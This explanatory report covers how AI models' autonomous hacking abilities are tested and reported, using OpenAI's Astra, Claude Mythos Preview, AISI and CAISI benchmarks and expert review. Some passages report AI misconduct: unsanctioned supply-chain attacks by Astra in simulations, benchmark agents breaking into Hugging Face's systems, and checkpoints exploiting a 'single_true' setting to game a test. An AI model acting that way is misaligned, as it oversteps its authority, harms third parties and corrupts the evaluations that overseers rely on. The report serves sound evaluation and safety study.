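# Preliminary assessments of AI models' cyber capabilities: tests, outside experts and the reporting of uncertain findings

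## What is a preliminary cyber assessment, and who makes it?

A preliminary cyber assessment is an early judgement of how well an AI model can attack computer systems. Its author, usually the company developing the model or a government institute with access to it, publishes the assessment before testing is complete and before readers can see most of the evidence. Further testing may change the conclusion.

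OpenAI issued a preliminary cyber assessment of Astra, a model it had not yet released, on 7 August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) centers on the phrase "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". "Critical" is a level in the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, and roughly means that a model can break into many well-protected systems with nobody guiding it.

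OpenAI's statement gave fairly little information about Astra. It included no scores and named neither the tests nor the experts whose "assessments" it cited. It did say that the evaluations had taken place over the past few days and that OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI was more specific about its own response. It was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it promised to bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. Delaying its next product goes against a company's commercial interests, which is some reason to take the statement seriously. But saying that a model may be dangerously capable also helps to advertise it. Sceptics had already accused OpenAI's rival Anthropic of exaggerating what its Claude Mythos Preview model could do, a dispute that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities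 overhyped?* (2026) tried to settle.

### Agents, flaws and exploits

A language model by itself only produces text. To test it as a hacker, evaluators run it as an agent: they add software that lets the model issue commands on a computer, read what comes back, choose a next step and go round again, sometimes for many hours. The tools matter a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists what Astra had when the company set it to attack a web browser: the browser's source code, debuggers, disassemblers (programs that turn compiled software back into readable instructions), web access, and up to 64 subagents to share the work. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release.)

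Breaking into a system takes two skills, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against treating them as the same. The first is finding a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could abuse. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes more data than it has set aside space for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. The second skill is writing an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to make the system do what its owner did not allow. With a buffer overflow, that could mean choosing the input precisely enough to make the machine run the attacker's own instructions.

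An attacker needs to find a flaw and write an exploit for it, but a test may measure only one of these skills. ExploitBench, a leading benchmark, gives the model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixed it, and asks it to write the exploit. A perfect score on this test is not evidence that the model could have found the flaw.

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, for which no fix exists yet. Defenders can't close it by installing an update, as they can with a known flaw, so they have to hope that some other layer of protection holds.

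Those other layers make a system a hardened target, meaning one with current security protections switched on and no flaw planted for the test. Browsers, for instance, run code from web pages inside a sandbox, a compartment with very limited access to the rest of the computer. An attacker whose exploit works inside the sandbox needs a second exploit to get out. In one of the tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra took control of a browser's JavaScript engine with the sandbox switched off, and Irregular said that a real attack would need a further step. In OpenAI's own browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the build it had beaten lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to beat the official release.

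Targets can be hardened to different degrees, and evaluators do not all use "hardened" to mean the same thing. OpenAI reports success against a hardened browser and operating system. In the same document, it also reports that Irregular observed no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". The two statements may well be compatible, but a reader cannot tell without knowing which defenses each tester had enabled.

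Autonomous cyber capability is a model's ability to attack computer systems when it has a goal and tools but no human help along the way. OpenAI describes most security research with AI agents as still a joint effort, in which a person directs the agent, points it at a part of the system they know, and pulls it back from dead ends. A model that assists in this way makes existing experts faster, while an autonomous one could let people with no expertise run attacks, and run many at once.

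In its browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI let its experts supervise for safety and validate results but forbade them to offer ideas. A person still intervened once in the browser test, telling Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release. That was a new instruction rather than a technical hint, but it shows that keeping supervision separate from help takes some care. A model working autonomously may also still be following a person's prompt. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, its staff told the model to attack and gave it network access.

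### Who tests, and what they can see

The developer's own testers have the most access. They can use every checkpoint (a saved version of a model during its development), versions trained not to refuse, and complete records of what the model did. They can also start first, so the earliest statements tend to come from them. Their employer decides what to publish. The "experts" in a developer's statement may include its own staff. For example, OpenAI's staff did part of the "expert-led assessments" of Astra that the company described in September, and Irregular did part. An outside expert is a security specialist or testing body that the developer does not employ, even if the developer pays for the work.

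The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023. It builds its own tests, including cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must link many steps to reach a goal. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a typical AISI report, a public post with scores, the computing budget and a frank paragraph on limits. AISI's weak point is that it can test unreleased models only if developers volunteer access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until it was sure that US systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic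 had declined to submit a model. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and probably sees more than it can discuss. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings.

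Some of this work is not made public. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, though CAISI published a joint assessment with AISI about six weeks later. A presidential order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered". It also called for a voluntary testing framework. The White House finalised one in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had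 sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Commercial testers such as Irregular work with the developer and get the model before release. Irregular's main suite tests a model on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared route in. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. Much of the detail has to stay private for a while because the flaws Astra found may still exist in systems people use.

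The last group is analysts who have only public evidence. Epoch AI assessed Mythos Preview without running its own tests, by combining about fifteen benchmarks from other people's publications into one index. The index put the model about seven months ahead of trend, mostly because of its exploit development. Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it used counts of newly reported vulnerabilities, which may have jumped simply because companies were suddenly spending far more on looking. Such analysts are better than insiders at comparing developers and noticing when two camps are arguing about different things.

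### From first checkpoint to re-test

An evaluation usually begins with quick automated benchmarks on an unfinished checkpoint. If the scores are high, specialists then test the model at length on real software. The developer compares the results with its capability thresholds (predefined levels of ability at which it has promised stronger protections), tightens its safeguards if necessary, and gives outside testers access. It publishes the system card at release. For Astra, OpenAI's published wording on whether the model met the threshold changed from "cannot rule out" on 7 August to "may meet" on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and to "now believe" on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The system card followed two days later, less than four weeks after the first statement.

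Developers and outside testers continue the assessment after the system card is published. OpenAI revised Astra's card several times during September, once to correct health-related scores after finding a misconfigured test. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

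Sometimes the model changes between tests. In AISI's first report, Mythos Preview failed one of the institute's two simulated networks, but a newer version completed both, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported. Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement over Mythos Preview to confusion between versions. People who saw little difference between it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at results from an early checkpoint, which did perform similarly to GPT-5.5.

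OpenAI announced its preliminary finding on 7 August, before testing was finished. It cited transparency, saying it wanted the public and the safety and security communities to know about a possible shift in capabilities. It also announced stricter controls in the same post, because its framework commits it to protections during development as well as at release. Waiting for certainty would have meant running the remaining tests without those protections. Such testing can be dangerous. Earlier in the summer, agents working through a hacking benchmark for OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though Astra was not involved. A developer with a requirement like OpenAI's has to act on suspicion, whether or not it tells the public.

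Testers may also have to report their findings before they have finished because of a release date. The framework in the June order would give the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Any tests unfinished by then would not inform the decision to share it.

The hardest deadline is the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once anyone can download them, the developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026. CAISI and AISI published their joint preliminary assessment on 23 July (CAISI, 2026). They had run only a small set of tests and based their overall estimate of K3's cyber capability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They did not explain the timing, but a partial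 assessment four days before the deadline was more useful than a thorough one in September would have been.

### A score, an ability and a risk

Reports on these findings often fail to separate three different claims. The first is the score, which counts what happened in a test and so leaves little room for dispute. For example, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

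The second claim, about ability in real conditions, requires an inference. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI was also cautious about the model's failure to complete a second network, built around industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the result gave little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

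The third claim is about risk to the world, which depends partly on things no hacking test measures, such as who can get hold of the model, whether its safeguards hold, and whether defenders, perhaps using the same model, can fix the flaws first. Irregular moved from its results to risk in a single sentence, writing that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". That is a reasonable opinion from people who had watched the model find zero-days, but their 226 challenges tested what Astra can do and provide very little evidence about how many attackers will get to use it.

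A few weeks without a catastrophe after a model's launch is weak evidence about what the model can do, since safeguards and limited access could also explain the lack of harm. Some sceptics nevertheless argued that the alarm about Mythos Preview was overdone because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

Headlines shorten the findings further. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) led with the delay and kept the word "capabilities". The Reuters story that Asharq Al-Awsat ran as *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* applied "critical" to the risk instead of the capability. The two can differ in OpenAI's usage. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and, in the same post, that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe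 harm enough to release the model.

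## How do tests measure autonomous hacking?

Evaluators use four main kinds of hacking test and count success differently in each, so scores from different kinds are barely comparable. The tasks range from solving self-contained puzzles to attacking current phones and databases that contain no deliberately planted flaws. Tests that more closely resemble real attacks are harder to grade and harder to repeat later on another model.

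### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the model gets access to a vulnerable server and must find a string of text hidden on it, the flag, by exploiting a weakness that the task's designer built in. A program then checks the model's answer against the flag. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) named easy grading as a main advantage of the format. AISI often has little time with a model before its release, and automatic grading lets it run hundreds or thousands of attempts.

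AISI's tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The institute sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides a 70-task subset used in comparisons over time as follows: 18 tasks for technical non-experts such as data analysts, 25 for apprentices with roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. The expert level gets the most attention, partly because no model could complete any expert task before April 2025. Because this subset has only 8 expert tasks, learning to reliably solve one more raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

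A high score shows that a model has the separate skills, but not whether it can combine them to attack a whole network, or do so unnoticed. Ghanem described the typical task as a handful of Linux containers that can all reach one another, with few false trails and no realistic monitoring. A real intruder spends a lot of time on dull exploration, which puzzle designers leave out because human players would hate it.

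A low score is ambiguous too. Grading is pass or fail, so a model that does nine tenths of the work gets the same zero as one that never found the weakness, and evaluators have to read the logs to tell them apart. A model may also fail because it ran out of its token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on tests including AISI's capture-the-flag tasks depend on how much text the testers let a model produce.

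### Exploit development

The 41 known flaws in ExploitBench are all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and date from 2024 or later. They are difficult targets. Under a Google bounty programme, the first researcher to submit a working exploit for any one of them could earn $10,000.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives the model V8's source code from before a flaw was fixed, several compiled versions, a short description of the flaw and the patch that repaired it. It does not provide an input that triggers the flaw, though some patches include a test that does. The model has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call. It can submit attempts for grading any number of times and keeps credit for anything it achieves.

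Credit comes as 16 capability flags, which Lee and Brumley arrange in five tiers:

| Stage | What the model must do | How the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw (2 flags) | Make V8 run the code that the patch changed | A special version of V8 records which lines ran |
| Trigger it (3 flags) | Make the flawed version crash or misuse memory | The same input runs on the flawed and fixed versions |
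| Control memory inside the engine (4 flags) | Read, write and forge data within V8's own sandbox | The grader hides random values for the exploit to find or change |
| Control memory outside the sandbox (5 flags) | Locate parts of the program in memory, and read and write anywhere in it | The grader hides random values outside the sandbox |
| Take control (2 flags) | Send the processor to a chosen address, then run the attacker's own code | The exploit must hit a random address, then make a system call that JavaScript cannot make |

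The last flag is arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any instructions in the target program. The random values are meant to stop cheating. Across the main runs, 429 submissions contained a memory address that the model had guessed or copied from an earlier attempt. None earned credit, because the addresses change between rounds of grading.

Partial credit makes the test more informative but a single percentage easy to misread. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that its ExploitBench score is the share of flags captured, not the share of flaws exploited. If all 16 flags applied to every flaw, a model could reach the third stage every time, never escape V8's sandbox, and still score 9 out of 16, or 56%. CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of about 41%, but in Lee and Brumley's main runs the same model did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any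 of the 41 flaws.

The flags also differ widely in difficulty. All nine models that Lee and Brumley tested reached the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, which mostly requires reading the patch. In the runs where Mythos Preview achieved code execution, it gained its first footholds inside the engine within about 40 turns but needed between 110 and 200 to finish. Most of the turns came after those first footholds, though Lee and Brumley's counts don't show the roughly tenfold increase in turns at each step that they describe.

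Even if a model achieved code execution on every flaw, the test wouldn't show whether it could have found the flaws without the patch. It also wouldn't show whether the exploit could escape the browser's outer sandbox, because the grader runs V8 in a small test program. Lee and Brumley also leave out what they call weaponization and reliability: giving the exploit a harmful payload, hiding it from security software, and making it work when the attacker doesn't know exactly which version the victim is running.

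A low score may slightly understate a model's ability. Some flaws make V8's compiler produce wrong code without causing a crash, and the grader can miss that a model has triggered one. An exploit that works only some of the time may get no credit, because it must succeed in all three of the grader's rounds. Lee and Brumley doubt that their 300-turn limit explains the weaker models' failures, since those models got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left.

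### Simulated networks

A cyber range comes closer to an actual intrusion. AISI's range The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in 4 subnets (separate sections of the network). The model starts with a foothold inside the network and a standard set of hacking tools, and in AISI's usual setup it can use up to 100 million tokens. Its goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which AISI groups into 9 milestones. The model has to map the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

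AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It has far fewer steps than the first range, but models took longer to beat it.

Both ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. Their designers built in a route to the goal, so a patient attacker always has something to find. The attack begins after the first break-in, so the model never has to gain initial access itself.

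The most important gaps are the lack of defenders and of penalties for setting off alarms. Ghanem said in early 2025 that the first thing to check in judging this kind of risk was probably whether a model can avoid getting caught. More than a year later, AISI's published results still came from ranges that did not test this, although the institute was developing versions with active defences. A model could complete The Last Ones even if its activity was conspicuous enough to get it removed from a monitored network within minutes.

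Other testers have tried to fill this gap. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private set of scenarios, ten of which the company used on Astra. The designers start from a real incident, map the attacker's choices as an attack tree (a diagram of possible routes and what each one requires), and build a new environment around it. The environments include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. In some scenarios, the model has to pick out login details from a recorded meeting. Keeping the scenarios private keeps their solutions out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic the defenders are. Irregular concedes that the simulations remain artificial and that it measures only coarsely how errors build up over a long attack.

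*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a public alternative from Fudan University, has eight ranges with 156 internal hosts, some of them with antivirus-style defences and honeypots, which are decoy machines that expose intruders. The best system tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin after a break-in, and 46.3% when the researchers supplied more concrete hints. Some systems altered their attack code to get past the defences. They also entered honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have noticed. AISI's two ranges cannot detect this kind of failure.

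When a model stalls on a range, the reason is often unclear. AISI notes that the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may have the skill but be unable to keep a long plan going. Because AISI has so few ranges, it treats them as weaker evidence than its capture-the-flag suite when comparing models.

### Average steps and full solves

Evaluators report range results as the average number of steps completed, which shows how far a model typically gets, and as the number of full solves, or attempts in which it reached the goal. These two measures can give different impressions.

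Mythos Preview fully solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The three full solves account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in total, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The average would also be 22 if all ten attempts had stopped at step 22, but an attacker who stops there has not stolen the database. One who succeeds three times in ten will probably steal it within a few tries, if nobody notices the failures. The number of full solves is therefore closer to what a defender cares about, but it can't distinguish between models that never finish, so the average is still useful for comparing those.

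The 32 steps differ in length, so completing 16 of them should not be read as completing half of an attack. AISI's estimate of 20 hours for the chain gives an average of under 40 minutes per step, but the steps range from a quick scan of the network to a long stretch of reverse engineering. They must also be completed in order, so a model that is stuck at step 11 gets no credit for anything it could have done at step 20. AISI saw a model get stuck this way when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled.

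Steps in different ranges also aren't comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges, the 32-step one in 6 of 10 attempts and the 7-step one in only 3 of 10.

### Real systems with no planted flaw

In the most realistic tests, such as Irregular's main suite, nobody knows in advance how to break in. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes how the company makes such tests repeatable. Each challenge has a fixed environment (the system under attack), objective and configuration (the model's starting access, tools, information and budget), and the model chooses how to reach the objective.

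In one challenge, the model controls an app with no special permissions on a physical phone and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder. In another, it has to write a spreadsheet file that makes a program read memory it shouldn't when the program opens the file. In a third, the model can only send the phone a text message. One model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant.

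To pass a test, a model usually has to retrieve a secret value that it can reach only if its attack works. Irregular also plants markers to detect partial progress. For example, a web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the objective.

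A success here is better evidence of real-world ability than a success in the other tests, because the same flaw may exist on many other people's systems. The reader still needs to know the configuration, since Irregular sometimes switches a protection off. The overall score also mixes two abilities, because some challenges use current software, where the model may have to discover a flaw, and others use older versions with flaws that are already public. Irregular labels which challenges are which.

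Failures are hard to interpret because these challenges, unlike puzzles or ranges, may have no way in that any attacker could find within the budget. Irregular can only predict how hard a challenge is, and it sorts challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite using features such as the strength of the defences, the amount of earlier scrutiny and the likely number of steps. These predictions are rough, as both Astra and the model before it solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Irregular therefore advises reading results across the whole suite.

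Real systems also change as flaws become public and companies release fixes, so a challenge that required a discovery in June may require only a web search in September. Irregular freezes its suite in dated snapshots and says that comparisons are valid only between models tested on the same snapshot at the same time. FrontierCyber is therefore a good way to compare two models now, but it is poor for tracking progress over several years.

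### Saturation

Irregular built FrontierCyber partly because older tests were becoming saturated. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Two models that both score 100% may be equally good, or one may be far better but the test has no tasks hard enough to reveal the difference.

In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation The Last Ones. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing the full simulation on average, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

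A saturated test can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, reveal that a new version has got worse, and separate weaker models from one another. The Last Ones still distinguished between open-weight models in July, when CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. For the strongest models, though, a near-perfect score establishes only a minimum level of ability.

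### Cyber time horizons

A cyber time horizon measures a model's ability by how long a human expert would need to do the hardest tasks that the model can do reliably. It does not depend on how long the model itself takes.

AISI calculates time horizons from its narrow suite of self-contained tasks. To establish how long each task takes a human, it timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on every task and records how often it succeeds. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, so AISI can estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This length is the model's 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

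The length of a model's horizon depends on the success rate chosen, here 80%. The usual method, which METR, a research non-profit, developed for software tasks, fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. Suppose that a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) halve every time the task length doubles, and that it has even odds, or a 50% chance, on two-hour tasks. On one-hour tasks its odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, and on half-hour tasks they are 4 to 1, or 80%. This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of thirty minutes. Two published horizons are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same success rate.

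AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and to about 94 minutes at the faster rate.

The February figure looks fairly reliable as a description of the past. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is removed, and METR's results for software imply a similar 4.2 months. The human times are less reliable, because experts differ in speed and AISI has few timings for its longest tasks. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model, because models struggle with some things that people do quickly and easily do others that take people hours.

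The measure had more serious problems with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

To find the task length at which success drops to 80%, AISI needs tasks long enough that the model sometimes fails. Without them, a curve that drops to 80% at 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one that does so at 200. AISI can say that these models are above its earlier trend but not by how much, and its error ranges extend very far upward. It also can't tell whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

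AISI can still calculate time horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, compared with up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. Without a limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but it is tight enough that the published horizons understate what the newest models can do. For the strongest models, the only real solution is longer tasks, which are expensive to build, and timing people on them is even more expensive.

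### CAISI's aggregate score

CAISI uses a different method to put models on one scale: item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. When students take different exams, their raw marks aren't comparable, because some exams are harder. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, from all the results.

CAISI does the same with models and test tasks. It gives each model an ability level, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

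p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When ability (θ) equals difficulty (δ), the chance of success is 50%. Software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. The odds of success are e^(θ − δ), so a fixed difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI scales its charts so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as in chess ratings.

A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, but its chance of success rises less than tenfold. Suppose one model solves a task 20% of the time. Its odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, and its chance of success is 2.5 divided by 3.5, or about 71%. The same lead would raise a 50% chance to about 91%, and a 1% chance to only about 9%. A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, roughly 3.2, which would raise a 20% chance to about 44%.

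The method can place a model on the scale even when it has taken only some of the tests, so CAISI could give Kimi K3 an overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, though with a wider confidence interval than it gave other models. But the method assumes that hacking ability is a single quantity, so that a model 400 points ahead has ten times the odds of success on every task, whether it involves attacking a browser or breaking a cipher.

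CAISI's own results only partly fit that assumption. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 about 41%. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%, but their order there could be due to chance because the scores are so close. The gap between the two models on the combined scale therefore depends partly on how many tasks of each kind CAISI includes.

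Saturation also affects this score. If a model solved every task in the collection, a higher θ would always fit the results better, so there would be no finite best estimate. CAISI would have to add tasks that the model fails, as AISI would for its time horizons.

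## What do outside experts add, and how independent are they?

An automatic grader can check only what its designer thought of in advance. It can confirm that a model retrieved a hidden string, but security specialists have to judge whether the target resembled anything people use and whether the model took a shortcut unavailable to a real attacker. As the strongest models approach the maximum score on older tests, early findings depend more on specialists' opinions, which are harder for readers to check than scores. So it matters who the specialists work for and what they are free to publish.

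### Building targets and catching broken tests

Whoever picks a test's target largely decides what a success will mean. For its Sandbox Bench test, OpenAI built 22 challenges around the kinds of software it uses in its own systems to run code, read files and filter outgoing network traffic. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. A reader who saw only the score would not know that a model can break one of these programs without escaping from OpenAI's network, because the company does not rely on this software alone for its security.

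Specialists also catch tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without knowing how many did. The number was always one. When OpenAI analysed the transcripts, it found that some unfinished checkpoints had inferred this from a setting on the test computer whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has decided to retire the test, partly for this reason.

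Graders can be faulty too. SEC-bench Pro, a public test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, checks whether a model has triggered the flaw it was meant to find. OpenAI concluded that the official grader was not accurate enough at this, so it added a second AI agent that reviews the first model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant source files would stop the attack. A specialist could do the same job by hand, but not for hundreds of attempts. The score now depends partly on how accurately the second agent analyzes the attack, so somebody still has to check a sample of its judgments.

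When a test uses real software, an expert also has to establish which versions the result applies to, because an exploit that works on the laboratory copy may fail on the version most people run. According to Irregular, a database flaw that Astra found was present in several release lines, including the latest available at the time. The finding therefore applies to servers that companies are using now.

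### Timing people on the same tasks

A human baseline measures how people perform on the task given to the model. AISI's time horizons depend on such baselines, but AISI has real timings for only a little over a third of its tasks. It uses estimates for the rest, and these could be too high or too low.

How much this matters depends on the pattern of the errors. If the experts' estimates were twice as long as they should be for every task, every model's horizon would be half as long as AISI thinks, but the doubling time would not change, because all the horizons would shrink by the same proportion.

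Errors that affect only the long tasks would distort the estimated growth rate more. At AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, horizons grow eightfold in about 14 months. If the tasks that set the latest horizons take people half as long as AISI assumes, and the times for shorter tasks are right, horizons have grown only fourfold in that period, and the doubling time is about 7 months. That is still fast, but a government would have about 50% more time to prepare between doublings.

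Even when people are actually timed on a problem, the result shows only how long those people took. Someone who has spent years on browser security may need an hour for a problem that takes an equally experienced network specialist a day.

### Rating how serious a flaw is

When a model finds thousands of flaws, people can't examine them all quickly, so the developer may let the model rate their severity. The rating usually reflects what an attacker could do with the flaw and what the attacker would need beforehand. A model that systematically overrates severity would make its discoveries look more dangerous than they are.

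In its April 2026 technical account of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that security professionals under contract to the company had reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

This is good evidence that the model's ratings were not wildly inflated, at least for flaws like the ones reviewed. It is weaker evidence about the thousands of other reports, unless the 198 were a representative sample. The percentages also don't show the direction of the disagreements. If the contractors rated almost all of the 22 disputed flaws lower than the model did, the model has a modest bias toward high ratings. Raters also tend to agree with a model more when they see its answer before giving their own.

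Anthropic has since added more sources. Its public dashboard of disclosed flaws lists separate severity ratings from Claude, the outside research firm that examined the finding, and the software's maintainers. Readers who filter by one source can also see how many findings that source has not assessed. The maintainers' ratings are probably the most useful, because maintainers know how people use the software and have no stake in how capable Claude looks. However, they may be tempted to play down flaws in their own product.

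### The browser and operating-system trials

OpenAI's trials of Astra against a browser and an operating system involved several of these tasks. The specialists had to check the results without steering the research.

OpenAI reports that in the browser trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built an exploit chain that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The attack took 29 hours on a build that the specialists then found to be under-protected, and another 12 on the official release. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the same figures, which match the system card.

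Without the specialists' check, an automatic grader would have recorded a success at hour 29, and OpenAI might have announced that Astra had beaten a hardened browser when it had beaten a somewhat weakened one. The 12 hours understate how long Astra needs to break the official release, because it began that stage with an attack that nearly worked. The total of 41 hours only approximates the time needed, since Astra might have gone about things differently if it had faced the official release from the start.

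In the operating-system trial, Astra achieved local privilege escalation within 12 hours. In this type of attack, someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine uses a flaw to gain powers that the account should not have. This is a serious capability, but it does not get an attacker onto the machine.

OpenAI's two descriptions of this trial don't quite match. In its 1 September statement, OpenAI wrote that Astra found multiple vulnerabilities in the operating system and "combined them" into an attack. In the system card two days later, it wrote that Astra found multiple vulnerabilities but used one of them to finish the exploit. The passages may describe different attempts, or one may be loosely worded. The difference matters a little because an attack that needs several flaws is usually harder to build than one that needs a single flaw. An outside reviewer with access to the logs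 could probably settle the question in an afternoon.

In the system card, OpenAI describes its targets as "including" a browser and an operating-system kernel and reports a success against each, but it doesn't give the total number of targets or attempts. Two successes in two attempts would be much more impressive than two in twenty. OpenAI also doesn't estimate how long a human team would have needed, so readers know how many hours Astra took but not whether that is fast.

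OpenAI is withholding the product names, detailed configurations and workings of the attacks because people may still be running unpatched versions. It has reported the flaws to the maintainers, who are in effect the first outsiders able to check the result. If they publish a fix, they will also confirm that the flaw was real. They can't confirm that Astra worked without help, because that would require the full record of the run.

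### Whose experts?

The specialists in both trials were OpenAI's own. The company cited "expert assessments" on 7 August and described the browser and operating-system work as "expert-led" on 1 September. It did not say who employed the experts until the system card, where it specified that "internal experts at OpenAI" had supervised the trials.

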